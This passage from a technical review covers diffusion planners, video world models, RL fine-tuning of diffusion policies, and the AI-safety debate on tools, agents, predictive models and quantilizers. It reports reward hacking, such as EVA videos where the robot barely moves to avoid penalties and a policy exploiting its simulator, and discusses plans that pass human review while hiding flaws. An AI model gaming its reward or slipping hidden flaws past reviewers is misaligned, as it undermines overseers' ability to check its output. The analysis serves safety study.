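| GVP-WM, video model as released | 56 | 12 | 4 | 86 | 76 |
| GVP-WM, fine-tuned video model | 80 | 30 | 6 | 94 | 90 |
| GVP-WM, expert's film | 98 | 72 | 36 | 100 | 100 |

GVP-WM clearly improves on inferring actions directly from the video, but its lead over search without a video is less certain. Each success rate comes from 50 trials and has a standard error of up to 7 points, so only the 16-point lead on the longer Wall task is large by comparison. GVP-WM was also faster than the cross-entropy method, taking 24 to 208 seconds per episode compared with 121 to 790.

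Planning with a bad video can work worse than planning without one. On the shortest Push-T task, GVP-WM succeeded 68% of the time with no video and 56% of the time with videos from the generator without fine-tuning. In those videos, the block changed shape, and the agent jumped to the goal or passed through the block. When Ziakas and colleagues fixed the states to those in the video and searched only for actions, success fell to 8% without fine-tuning and 12% with it.

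Blurring an expert's video by averaging every five consecutive frames cut UniPi's success rate from 52% to 4%, but GVP-WM's only from 98% to 94%. GVP-WM's correction is only as good as its world model, however, so a plan that satisfies a faulty model may still fail on the robot.

### Rewarding films that decode into smooth actions

EVA changes the video model itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, pass each generated film through a fixed inverse dynamics model and score the resulting actions. The reward is

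R = −(jerk penalty + acceleration penalty + penalties for exceeding the robot's speed and acceleration limits)

with a weight on each term. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose that a joint's commands, 1/16 of a second apart, are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 radians. The velocity flips between 1.6 and −1.6 radians per second, which implies accelerations of about 51 radians per second squared. The steady sequence 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 has no acceleration and incurs no smoothness penalty. Reinforcement learning then updates the video model towards films with higher rewards.

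Human raters judged the robot's motion plausible in 91.4% of videos after this training, up from 70.5%. Ratings for following the instruction barely changed (89.5% against 90.5%), as expected, since the reward ignores the task. On 21 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, success rose from 45.8% to 52.3%, with gains on 18 tasks. On three groups of tasks from another benchmark, it rose by 6.5 to 7.5 points. The gain was almost the same, 6.2 points, when a separately trained inverse dynamics model decoded the videos, so the video model had not merely learned to exploit the decoder that supplied its reward.

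Wang and colleagues also used the reward without retraining the model. On three tasks, the original model succeeded 53.0% of the time. Generating four videos and executing the one with the highest reward raised this to 63.3%, close to the 65.0% that EVA reached with a single video. Smoothing the original model's actions afterwards didn't help (51.7%).

A robot can avoid every penalty in this reward by never moving. After prolonged training of the model, Wang and colleagues found high-reward videos in which the robot barely moved, touched objects wrongly or had an unrealistic shape. They penalized departures from the original model and stopped training when the videos no longer visibly improved.

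### Is the guidance scale a usable dial here?

There is no good evidence either way. The papers on UniPi, VERA, GVP-WM and EVA do not report how task success changes with the guidance scale, and a search found no such test elsewhere. Du and colleagues give the guidance formula but not the scale they used.

The closest thing to a test is varying GVP-WM's weight λᵥ, which sets how closely the plan follows the video. On the shortest Push-T task, raising it from 0 to the chosen value of 1 increased success from 54% to 56% with the video model as released, from 72% to 82% with the fine-tuned model, and from 92% to 98% with an expert's video. Ziakas and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 50 when tuning but report success only for 0 and 1, so the results don't show whether too high a weight reduces success. The weight also takes effect after the video exists, whereas the guidance scale changes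 which video the model generates.

A video planner's success could peak at a moderate guidance scale and then fall, as the state-space subgoal planner's did. Users could easily miss this peak if they chose the scale by an automated rating of how good the videos looked. A direct test would vary the scale while keeping the video model and the inverse dynamics model fixed, and execute the resulting plans.

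## What changes when the objective is trained into the weights?

Training an objective into a diffusion model's weights makes the model produce high-return behaviour without guidance at run time. The trained model can also produce behaviour that the original model almost never does. However, the user usually loses the guidance scale and must retrain the model to change its objective. Training and guided sampling can still have the same target, because the ideal result of training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution.

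Most of this work tunes diffusion policies, which generate the next few actions without any future states.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

Policy-gradient methods run a policy, see which actions led to high returns, and make those actions more likely. This requires a formula for the probability of each action, and a diffusion policy has no usable one because countless sequences of partly denoised actions could have led to the same final action. Each denoising step, however, samples from a Gaussian, whose probability is easy to compute.

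*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) introduces DPPO, a method that uses this fact by nesting one decision process inside another. In the outer process, the robot is in state s, acts and receives a reward. In the inner process, the state is the pair (s, aⁱ), where aⁱ is a partly denoised action, and the choice is the slightly cleaner action aⁱ⁻¹. The reward is zero until the last inner step, when the robot executes the finished action a⁰ and receives the environment's reward. The inner process then restarts from fresh noise. An episode of 100 decisions with 10 denoising steps each becomes a chain of 1,000 Gaussian choices.

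Training starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, then repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy in many simulated environments in parallel and record every intermediate action.
2. Compute the advantage of each executed action, which is the return that followed minus the return a critic expected from that state.
3. Assign this advantage to all the denoising steps that produced the action, with less weight on the noisier ones.
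4. Make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a denoising step has mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.35. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the mean, and raising it to 0.32 makes the drawn value 1.08 times as likely. DPPO uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose objective stops increasing once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.1. The limit keeps the policy close to the one that collected the latest data.

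Ren and colleagues usually tuned only the last denoising steps. For policies that received exact states, they trained with 20 steps and tuned the last 10, while a frozen copy of the original network ran the first 10. For policies that received camera images, they replaced the original 100 steps with a faster sampler and tuned its 5 steps. Tuning only 3 steps could slow learning and lower final performance.

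The noise in each step also lets the policy explore. The original schedule shrinks this noise to about 0.0001 by the end, too little for the policy to discover anything new, so DPPO sets a minimum of 0.01 to 0.1. On one manipulation task, training collapsed unless the minimum was 0.1.

### What DPPO achieved

Ren and colleagues tested DPPO on simulated locomotion, kitchen tasks, four manipulation tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, and three furniture-assembly tasks. They compared it with other ways of tuning diffusion policies and with Gaussian policies, which predict a single mean action and add noise.

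DPPO had its clearest advantage on long manipulation tasks that reward only success. On Transport, Robomimic's two-armed task, it exceeded 90% success with exact states. With camera images, it passed 50%, while the Gaussian policy stayed at 0%. On furniture assembly, DPPO improved in all six settings, whereas the Gaussian policy fell to zero in most of the harder ones. DPPO was weaker where tasks were easier to explore. Methods that reuse old data learned HalfCheetah from far fewer trials, and a Gaussian policy did slightly better on one assembly task.

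Ren and colleagues also moved the policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to attach a table leg, without any training on real data. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. The Gaussian policy reached 88% in simulation, but on the real arm it moved jerkily and failed every trial. Adding a penalty for departing from the demonstrations lowered the Gaussian policy's success rate in simulation to 53% but raised its real success rate to 50%.

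"Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization" attributes the results of its method, DPPO, partly to where the policy explores. A Gaussian policy adds noise once, to the final action. A diffusion policy adds noise at every denoising step, and the next step pulls the action back towards the demonstrations, so the actions it tries tend to resemble sensible behaviour. This helps only if the demonstrations already contain something close to a solution.

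### The same target as guidance

DPPO maximizes return and nothing else. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a tutorial, add a penalty for leaving the original model. Let pᵢ be a denoising step of the original model and qᵢ the same step after tuning. For a finished sample τ⁰ with return J, training then maximizes

E[J(τ⁰)] − (1/β) · Σᵢ E[KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)]

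The sum of the step-by-step divergences equals the KL divergence between the two models' full denoising paths. The training problem is therefore the one that the tilted distribution solves, but over paths instead of plans. Its solution reweights each of the original model's paths by exp(βJ(τ⁰)). Because that weight depends only on the final plan τ⁰, the finished samples follow p(τ) · exp(βJ(τ)) / Z, the same distribution that guidance is meant to sample from.

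The two also agree at each step. In the optimal tuned model,

qᵢ(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) ∝ pᵢ(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) · exp(V(τⁱ⁻¹)), with V(τⁱ) = log E[exp(βJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

The gradient of V is the exact guidance term, so a guided denoising step approximates the trained model's step. Training builds the correction into the network's weights. Uehara and colleagues therefore classify guidance with the training algorithms, although it changes no weights.

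In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use control theory to reach the same optimum, treating tuning as a choice of how to reweight each original denoising step. They derive a version of PPO that includes the penalty and a second method that needs no policy gradient. The second method draws samples from the original model and repeats ordinary denoising training on them, with each sample's loss multiplied by exp(βJ). With unlimited data and a perfect network, this gives the exact score of the tilted distribution at every noise level, which avoids the approximation that guidance makes on partly denoised plans.

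A few samples can dominate the loss. For the robot that walks, jogs or sprints for returns of 1, 2 and 3, the weights at β = 1 are 2.7, 7.4 and 20. At β = 5, one sprint counts as much as 22,000 walks.

The equivalence also requires that training be free to change the starting noise and every denoising step. Suppose the first ten steps are frozen and already determine that 90% of plans will be walks. The later steps then cannot reach the tilted distribution unless they can still turn a walk into a sprint. Adding a penalty to DPPO's partial tuning would therefore not generally give exact tilting, although this conclusion comes from the mathematics and not from an experiment.

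### What happens without the penalty

Without the penalty, the theoretical optimum puts all the probability on whatever earns the highest reward, which corresponds to an infinite β. In practice, training stops before reaching that optimum, and the distance from the original model depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the noise.

PPO limits how far each round of updates moves the policy from its previous version, but not how far the policy moves from the original over many rounds. Ren and colleagues stop a round if the KL divergence from the previous version reaches 1, but this limit never took effect. If each update moves a Gaussian's mean by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergence per update is only 0.005 nats. After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved ten standard deviations and the divergence from the original is 50 nats.

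Ren and colleagues left the penalty out because exploration near the demonstrations already kept behaviour natural. The real-robot result supports that judgement for one task but does not measure how far the policy moved. A user who kept the original network could measure this by comparing the two models' means at each step.

In their PPO experiments on images, Yang, Ryu and colleagues set the penalty weight, 1/β, to 0.0001. At the optimum, a difference of 0.001 in an image's score would then change its odds by a factor of 22,000. Training ran for 2,400 updates and may have stopped well short of that optimum, so β describes the target but not necessarily the trained model.

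### Shorter chains and better teachers

DPPO's long chain of choices makes it hard to tell which choice led to a reward. In *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) draw all the random noise in advance and treat it as part of the state, so the denoising steps form one ordinary function from state and noise to action. Adding a little noise to the final action gives PPO the action probability it needs, and the gradient flows back through every denoising step. Starting from random weights, the new method learned two locomotion tasks about as fast as PPO with a plain network, while DPPO learned them more slowly. When fine-tuning trained policies, the new method beat DPPO on locomotion and matched it on Robomimic.

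*MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon et al., 2026) tunes the diffusion policy by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A planner based on MPPI takes candidate action sequences from the policy, adds random ones, and improves them in a learned model of the environment. The policy then imitates the resulting trajectories, using its ordinary denoising loss. The table compares the policy before tuning, DPPO, and MODIP with and without its planner at run time. Locomotion figures are raw returns, and kitchen figures are success rates.

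| Task | Before tuning | DPPO | MODIP, policy alone | MODIP with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,108 | 4,290 | 1,179 | 13,775 |
| Walker2D | 5,721 | 2,848 | 6,044 | 6,081 |
| Hopper | 3,050 | 1,612 | 3,074 | 3,115 |
| Kitchen, complete data | 41% | 88% | 77% | 94% |
| Kitchen, partial data | 32% | 67% | 74% | 98% |

On Walker2D and Hopper, the tuned policy no longer needed the planner. On the kitchen tasks, the weights captured much but not all of the gain. On HalfCheetah, the policy alone did worse than before tuning, so nearly all of the performance depended on planning at run time. DPPO's performance on locomotion probably dropped because DPPO needs many trials and the computing budget was fixed.

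### Keeping a dial after training

Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization, or DIPOLE, keeps an adjustable strength. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train one policy mostly on good actions and another mostly on bad ones. If G is an action's advantage, the first policy weights the action's loss by S = 1/(1 + exp(−βG)) and the second by 1 − S. Both weights stay between 0 and 1, so no single action can dominate. At run time, the sampler combines their noise predictions:

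ε̃ = (1 + ω) · ε_good − ω · ε_bad

In theory, this samples from the original policy reweighted by S · exp(ωβG). For the robot with three gaits, with β = 1 and G measured relative to the average return, the chance of sprinting is 2% at ω = 0, 35% at ω = 2 and 87% at ω = 4, with no retraining. But training the objective into the weights doesn't make ω any better calibrated. The formula is exact only for clean actions. On noisy ones it makes the same error as classifier-free guidance, and Liang and colleagues justify it only for fairly small ω.

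DIPOLE's main tests also used best-of-N selection. Without it, DIPOLE scored lower on all nine tasks of one benchmark, for example 256 instead of 442 on running with a simulated walker, and beat an earlier method based on classifier-free guidance on only five of the nine.

Liang and colleagues also tuned a billion-parameter driving model. Training on scenarios separate from the test set raised its score on a simulated driving benchmark from 88.3 to 89.7. Training on the test scenarios, with rewards but no recorded human driving, gave 94.8, compared with 89.0 for DPPO. The larger gain measures how well DIPOLE optimizes for known scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the model drives in new ones.

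Diffusion Controller also lets users adjust the strength of the trained change. It freezes the original model and trains a small side network s, so that the prediction becomes ε₀ + λ · s. Setting λ to 0 restores the original model, 1 gives the trained model, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. In image generation, values above 1 improved results further. The side network was easier to adjust than LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices inside the model, but it was much less effective after PPO training. An automatic judge preferred its images to the original model's 70% of the time, compared with 90% for LoRA.

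### Steering at run time or training in advance

A tuned policy usually runs faster because it needs only its ordinary denoising steps, whereas guidance adds a gradient computation or a second prediction at each step. Habi, the small network that imitates a planner's choices, provides the clearest measurement. It decided far faster than the planner, but this speedup overstates the benefit of training alone because much of it came from dropping denoising. MODIP's planner took about 30 milliseconds per decision on HalfCheetah, after 25 hours of training. DIPOLE loses part of the speed advantage because it runs two denoisers.

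Guidance makes it easier to change the objective, as Janner and colleagues did in their block-stacking tasks. A DPPO policy needs new trials and further training for each new reward. This follows from the method, but Ren and colleagues did not test it as a comparison. The two approaches can also be combined, as Huang and colleagues did on a walking robot.

Guidance also keeps the objective where a user can query it. The return predictor will score any plan, even a bad one, although it may be a neural network that is hard to interpret. In a tuned policy, the reward is gone after training. The user can recover a trace of it by keeping the original model, because at the exact penalized optimum

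J(τ) = (1/β) · ln(q(τ)/p(τ)) + constant

The difference between the two networks' noise predictions then shows which way training pushes a noisy plan. This is an inference from the theory. If there is no penalty, or training is unfinished, the difference shows what training did but not what the reward was.

Guidance can be turned off by setting its scale to zero, but undoing training requires a saved copy of the original weights or a removable module, as in Diffusion Controller. DIPOLE's driving model also keeps its changes in removable LoRA modules, but no value of its adjustable parameter ω exactly restores the original policy.

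Guided sampling and fine-tuning are both vulnerable to errors in the reward. If both reach the tilted distribution at the same β, they exploit a faulty return estimate equally. In practice, their risks differ. Uehara and colleagues warn that when the reward is learned from a fixed dataset, tuning can lead a model to unfamiliar samples that score well but are bad. They also count this same ability to go beyond the training data as an advantage of tuning.

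Training on real outcomes can correct such errors. In DPPO, an overrated action that fails in the simulator earns no reward and becomes less likely, whereas a guided planner with a fixed critic would keep choosing it. But the policy can then learn to exploit the simulator. This is probably why the Gaussian policy's success rate fell from 88% in simulation to 0% on the real robot, and why EVA produced high-reward videos in which the robot barely moved. When users discover such an error, they can lower a guided planner's guidance scale at its next decision. A tuned policy will repeat the mistake until someone retrains it or restores the old weights.

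## Are these systems predictors or agents?

A diffusion planner is trained as a predictor but can become an agent when it is used. The denoiser learns only to reconstruct recorded behaviour, but a controller that steers it towards a goal, executes the result and plans again behaves much like an agent. Published tests of agency give conflicting results for such systems, because some depend only on what a system does and others on how it would respond to changes.

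The question comes from AI safety, where several proposals assume that an AI which only predicts or advises is safer than one that acts.

### Tools, predictors and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as a model for advanced AI. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool. It calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then shows a person that action, the likely intermediate outcomes and other good options. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that must prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, which a person could read before rejecting the first.

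Diffuser's loop produces a complete plan, then executes the plan's first action. If a user stopped the loop before that action and read the plan, Diffuser would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, without any change to its network or guidance.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay replying to such proposals, argues that agents will displace tools because they are faster and learn better. If human review takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. The walking robot that Huang and colleagues controlled needs a new action every 20 milliseconds, which leaves no time for review, though there is time when a maze planner makes only one plan per episode.

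The essay claims that agents, when learning, can choose which data to collect and how much to compute. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, since their robot walked reliably only after training on its own simulated attempts. The essay also points out that tools affect the world through their users. Drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic, and people who come to trust a tool check its answers less.

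*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines a related idea, having a powerful predictive model describe a successful plan and then carrying that plan out. The paper warns that asking for a better plan adds risk because it means conditioning on something less likely. Suppose a hostile AI wrote 1% of the documents a model might predict, and half of those contain a brilliant plan. If 1% of human documents also contain one, a document with a brilliant plan has a 34% chance of coming from the hostile AI. If the user asks for a plan so brilliant that only 0.1% of human documents contain one, but half of the AI's documents still do, the chance rises to 83%.

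The same arithmetic applies to a guided planner, though this is an inference. The 1% of plans that go through a wall correspond to the hostile documents, and a high predicted return corresponds to brilliance. As the user asks for higher returns, a larger share of the qualifying plans go through the wall.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. To reduce the risk that agency emerges, the paper suggests training the system with an objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, or limiting it to counterfactual questions. Diffuser's denoiser meets the first condition because its loss depends only on a fixed set of recordings, yet Janner and colleagues built a controller around it that acts. Keeping a predictor non-agentic therefore depends at least as much on restricting its use as on how it was trained.

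### When predicting and planning are the same calculation

In control as inference, a planner computes the distribution of trajectories given that every step is optimal. A predictor of optimal runs computes the same distribution. For example, when a model inpaints a maze route between a given start and goal, the route is both a forecast of how the ball would travel between those points and a plan for getting it to the goal.

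An accurate prediction can make a poor plan when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, conditioning on a high return favoured the gamble, even though the safe action had the higher average return. The conditioned distribution correctly describes what usually comes before a high return, but using it as a plan also assumes that the chosen actions, and not luck, will bring about the rest of the trajectory.

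### Tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting a system's behavior. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and is appropriate where it is useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the difference with a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

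Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a probability by comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's actions. A device follows fixed rules from inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. With even odds at the start,

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here each M is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all explanations of that kind. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds that it was an agent were more than 900 to 1. The test classified it as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, but still as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

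*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese in the right one 90% of the time. Ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going left would be better. A mouse that learned of this change and went left would be an agent.

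Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test considers only actual behaviour. It could therefore classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Their own definition excludes the rock, and also a thermostat, which would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled rooms. Likewise, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is.

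MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a matter of degree. Their score is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U. For one choice among n options, the score is

max over β of E[ln π_β(choice)] + ln n, with π_β(choice) ∝ exp(β · U(choice))

The average is over the system's actual choices. When a mouse has two options, it scores 0.19 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, 0.69 if it always does, and 0 if it moves at random. Rescaling U doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect, and a system that reliably does the worst thing scores as high as one that reliably does the best.

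*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* classifies systems by when they optimize. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to the current situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned in advance a mapping from situations to answers. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, whereas more computing power only helps an amortized one reproduce the distribution of answers in its data more exactly. The post argues that they therefore differ in safety, because enough computation can take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour, while an amortized one tends to stay close to what it learned.

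### Four set-ups

None of these works tests a diffusion planner, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions.

| Set-up | Does a goal predict its behaviour well? | Does it adapt to a new reward without retraining? | Does it adapt to new dynamics without retraining? | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampler | Only if the recordings share a goal | No | No | Amortized |
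| Guided sampler that replans | Yes, if guidance is strong enough | Yes, with a predictor for the new reward | No | Amortized, with steering at run time |
| Sampler with tree search | Yes | Yes, with a new score | Only through the score | Direct, among amortized proposals |
| Reward-tuned policy | Yes | No | No | Amortized |

The tests probably give opposite answers for the reward-tuned policy. It may pursue its goal competently, so Orseau and colleagues' test would probably classify it as an agent. They make this point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without search. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of that network than a description of its weights. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the frozen policy is not an agent, because it would keep acting the same way if its actions stopped working.

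Behavioural tests can classify even an unguided maze sampler as an agent. The ball in the Maze2D recordings travels between random places, so a sampled ball might look like an agent that keeps changing its goal. Orseau and colleagues found such a case in their grid, where a triangle changed its target on the way. Treating the triangle as a device explained its movement better than treating it as an agent with one fixed goal, but treating it as an agent whose goal could change explained the movement far better than either.

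A guided planner with a frozen prior adapts to a new reward but not to new dynamics. Its user can replace the return predictor or fix a different goal, but the denoiser still generates movements that worked when the data were recorded. When Zhou and colleagues weakened one joint of a simulated walker, Diffuser's score fell to 25.9. Replanning took account of the body's current position, but each new plan was still suited to a healthy joint. A planner that uses a simulator, such as Pan and colleagues' Model-Based Diffusion, can adapt if someone updates the simulator. Tree search adapts only to changes that affect its score. For example, a search that scores plans with a map of the walls can avoid a new wall once the map includes it.

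*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) helps explain why adapting to new dynamics is hard. The paper shows that if a policy adapts well to many changes in its environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from those adaptations alone. In simulations, the reconstruction worked even when the policy was allowed to make fairly poor decisions. A planner that adapted to any change in dynamics would therefore have to contain much of this causal knowledge, which recordings of one healthy machine may not provide.

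MacDermott and colleagues' measure can rate a planner with moderate guidance as less goal-directed than one with no guidance, even though guidance makes its choices depend on the return. The earlier robot walks, jogs or sprints for estimated returns of 1, 2 and 3, with recorded probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Without guidance, its score for pursuing return is 0.74 out of a possible 1.10, because it reliably picks the option with the lowest return. The score falls to 0.02 at β = 2 and rises to 0.86 at β = 5. This happens because the measure compares behaviour with random choice, while guidance starts from recorded behaviour. The KL divergence from the prior uses the right baseline and rises steadily with β.

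The distinction between direct and amortized optimization separates guidance from search most clearly. At a fixed β, more computation brings an ideal guided sampler closer to the tilted distribution but never past it. Selecting from more samples, or searching a larger tree, keeps moving the chosen plan towards the highest-scoring one that the prior can produce, which may be a plan that the critic overrates.

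### Where is the agency?

If agency lies in the objective, a planner without guidance is only a predictor. The block-stacking experiment is the best argument for this view. Janner and colleagues used one network for three tasks and changed only the guidance. Nothing else specified which block should go on top. But a system can have an objective without acting on it. Google Maps also scores routes, yet Karnofsky calls it a tool because it displays the best route and leaves the driving to the user.

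Others would place agency in the loop, where the system acts, observes the result and acts again. This loop lets a system keep pursuing a goal when something goes wrong. Luo and colleagues' planner, for example, succeeded more than twice as often in the giant ant maze when it could replan. But a thermostat also has a feedback loop, and few people would call it an agent in a sense that matters for safety.

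Kenton and colleagues' analysis of actor-critic learning supports the view that agency belongs to the whole system. One network, the critic, is trained only to predict the reward for each action accurately, and another, the actor, is trained only to choose actions the critic rates highly. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Diffuser has a similar structure. Its denoiser learns to predict noise and its return predictor learns to predict returns, so neither training loss rewards a high return, but together they produce plans with high predicted returns. A safety case that relies on each part being only a predictor would miss this.

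The prior may also contain agency already, if it learned from goal-directed behaviour. The stacking results support this view. Diffuser learned from a conventional planner's goal-directed demonstrations, and it built towers without any guidance and did hardly any better on the guided tasks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the same observation about GPT-3, which could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

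How goal-directed a prior becomes probably depends on what its recordings have in common. The stacking demonstrations all build something, so a typical sample does too. The maze recordings lead to random places, so an unguided sample is not directed toward the user's goal. Where the recordings share a purpose, a system with its guidance scale set to zero will still competently carry out the recorded behaviour if its controller keeps executing plans.

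### Does the answer depend on where one draws the boundary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent in an absolute sense. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Judging whether a system has each property requires a choice that the system does not determine. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule from inputs to outputs must change. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

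Views about where agency lies in a diffusion planner differ roughly depending on what is counted as part of the system. The denoiser alone contains no reward. A broader definition of the system includes the return predictor, and still broader ones include the replanning loop, the user who chooses goals, or the process that trained the networks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, since which variables count as decisions depends on which variables the researcher includes.

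*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition, as well as attempts to find goals in a model's internal states. The meaning of "agent" is also unsettled. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), researchers already lacked an agreed definition in 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion, which requires autonomy, perception, social ability and initiative, from a strong one that adds human-like properties such as belief and intention.

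Even so, engineers can answer many safety questions about a planner without deciding whether it is an agent, as long as they specify the system and the change they are testing. For example, they can test whether a particular planner adapts to a weakened joint, whether more computation moves its plans further from the recordings it was trained on, and whether a person can stop it before it acts.

### What a separate objective lets people check

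A guided planner keeps its objective outside the denoiser and outputs the future it predicts. The user can read the plan before it is carried out, as Karnofsky wanted, and later compare it with what happened. A large gap suggests that the model is wrong about the world. The comparison is necessary because a plan can look fine and still fail, as VERA's generated videos did on a real robot arm.

A plan includes only the variables the model was given. A Maze2D plan lists the ball's position and velocity, so it would not show a fragile object on the route. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Stuart Armstrong with a related concern, that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people or present a suggestion in its most attractive light.

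Human review can also become a form of optimization. If a person looks at 50 plans and approves the best-looking one, they are doing best-of-N selection with their own judgement as the critic. This favors a plan with a flaw they cannot see over one with no hidden flaws that looks worse. Accepting or rejecting a single plan applies much less optimization pressure but loses the gains from selection.

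These systems may also have objectives besides the visible one. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that a network trained to map inputs to answers could learn to run an internal search. The post considers this difficult within a single pass through the network, but describes how a search could form across several passes that hand information on. Diffusion sampling has this structure, since each denoising step takes the previous step's output as its input. No experiment covered here looks for such a search in a trajectory model.

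### Is a cap on guidance a quantilizer?

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limited kind of optimizer called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a system that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top proportion q. If the base distribution is the actions a person would be likely to take, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best tenth of them.

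If costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. When q is 0.1, for example, the quantilizer samples from the top tenth of the base distribution. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most ten times as high. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. It matters most when the utility estimate is wrong, because the quantilizer cannot put all its probability on one overrated action.

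Replacing actions with plans and the base distribution with the trajectory prior allows a direct comparison with guidance and selection. The comparison is an inference, but the arithmetic for the three-gait robot is exact. In this table, each method is set so that no gait becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the prior. The last column again covers the case where sprints fail and return 0.

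| Method | Walk | Jog | Sprint | Estimated return | True return if sprints fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting, β ≈ 1.31 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| Best of 10 samples | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.80 |

The quantilizer does best because it multiplies the probability of every plan above the cutoff by the full factor of ten, while tilting does this only for the sprint. Taylor shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. But q can still be set too low, since the robot would always sprint at q = 0.01.

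Best-of-N selection has the same kind of guarantee, with N in place of 1/q. A cap on β gives a much weaker one, because exact tilting can multiply a plan's probability by up to e^(βR), where R is the range of possible returns. For the robot, this limit is about 55 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 5. If the return predictor's outputs have no fixed range, a cap on β sets no limit in advance.

Limiting the KL divergence from the prior does not solve this either, because the divergence is an average over plans. Suppose the prior produces a disastrous plan 0.1% of the time. A distribution only 1 nat from the prior could produce it 22% of the time. A quantilizer that samples from the top 37% of plans is also 1 nat from the prior, but it would produce the disastrous plan at most 0.27% of the time.

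Real guidance is even less like a quantilizer. The sampler does not draw from the tilted distribution, and strong guidance can push plans into regions that the prior almost never reaches. The guarantee for selection also depends on the prior. A learned model can produce plans that pass through walls even if no recording does, and a tenfold limit applies to the model's own rate of bad plans, not the rate in the recordings. MIRI likewise notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution.

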